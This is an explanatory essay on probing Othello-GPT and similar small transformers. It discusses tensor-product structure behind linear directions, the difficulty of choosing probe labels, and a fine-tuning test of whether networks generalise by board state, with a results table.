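The circle of weekdays shows that a linear probe can succeed and still miss how features relate to each other. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* raises the same possibility for Othello-GPT. It largely rebuilds the model's 192 tile directions from shared vectors for tiles and labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that linear directions in general may be projections of more structured representations.

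They illustrate this with a small transformer that Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues trained on multi-digit multiplication. Its activations form one cluster for each digit, and a direction pointing at each cluster's centre is enough to read the digit. A list of these ten directions would be accurate but would leave out the arithmetic in how the clusters are arranged. The clusters sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, and the position around the pentagon gives the remainder after division by 5. Parity and remainder together identify each digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit with remainder 2.

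For Othello-GPT, the evidence is weaker than for the prism. The tile vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, but Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg did not study how this shared structure relates to the network's mechanisms. One test would be to check whether some component of Othello-GPT uses what tiles have in common, for example whether one neuron responds in the same way to several tiles in the same row because they share a row vector.

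If they are right, the reading and editing versions of the hypothesis would still hold for Othello-GPT, since a projection can be read and edited. But a sum of feature vectors would be an incomplete description, because it treats "c3 is mine" and "d3 is mine" as unrelated terms.

### A small game with an exact state

Nanda lists several reasons to be cautious about extending the result to language models. Othello has far fewer possible states than the world that language describes. Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than its task needs, while language models always have too few for theirs. Othello also has an exact solution, which language lacks.

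Exact board states help most with the relabelling, because a program can replay any game and label every tile correctly, either by colour or as "mine" and "theirs". Nanda could therefore test new labels quickly, and he got his main results in about 20 hours. In a language model, nobody can compute the true value of most features at every word. When a probe fails there, the labels may be wrong, the feature may be absent, or the encoding may be nonlinear, and researchers have few ways to tell which. The Othello result shows that wrong labels can make a linear encoding look nonlinear, but it gives no general method for finding the right ones.

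A linear encoding of the board also doesn't show that a network would use the board for anything other than predicting moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks on Othello games and then fine-tuning them on new tasks. Their method avoids the relabelling problem because it depends only on whether two move sequences lead to the same board, whereas the results of ordinary probes, they note, change with how the board is described.

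They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 210 openings of ten moves each that all lead to the same board by different orders of play, along with the shorter sequences within them.
2. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two sequences leading to the same board had the same label.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.
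4. They compared the fine-tuned networks' predictions for pairs of other sequences.

A network that generalises by board should give the same answer to sequences with the same board, which the first score in the table measures. It should also treat different boards as unrelated, which the second score measures. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative model. "Untrained" networks started the new tasks without having seen any games.

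| Network | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent network (RNN), untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| Recurrent network (RNN), trained on Othello | 0.632 | 0.797 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer treat identical boards more consistently, and it made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board as the basis for learning new tasks. They also found that the networks tended to give the same answer to different boards with the same legal moves, which suggests that the networks generalise partly by legal moves, as their training rewarded.

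The score for different boards is weak evidence against a linear encoding of the board. In a linear code, boards that differ on only a few tiles have similar activations, so a network fine-tuned on 100 examples will tend to give them the same answer. This counts as a failure in the test because the labels are random. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than other boards, which could explain part of the grouping by legal moves.

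The score for identical boards is harder to dismiss. Two move sequences that reach the same board should produce nearly the same activations along the tile directions. If the fine-tuned network often answers differently for the two sequences, it must be relying on other information, such as move order. A linear probe would not reveal this, because it ignores whatever else the activations contain.

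Vafa and colleagues did not test Othello-GPT. Their transformer had 12 layers and a width of 768. They report that every network's top move was legal about 90% of the time, but also describe the rate as nearly 100%. Othello-GPT's rate is 99.99%. If the lower figure is right, their transformer may have had a poorer representation of the board to generalise from.

They also tested whether networks could learn three new functions of the board: whether Black or White has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Networks that did better on the two scores generally learned these functions better. All three functions depend on absolute colour. A network that stores mine and theirs can use a weighted sum to tell whether the player to move is ahead, but it has to combine that with the turn to tell whether Black is ahead,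 which is the same exclusive-or problem. Some of the difficulty in these tasks could therefore come from the choice of labels, and testing the same functions for the player to move would show how much.
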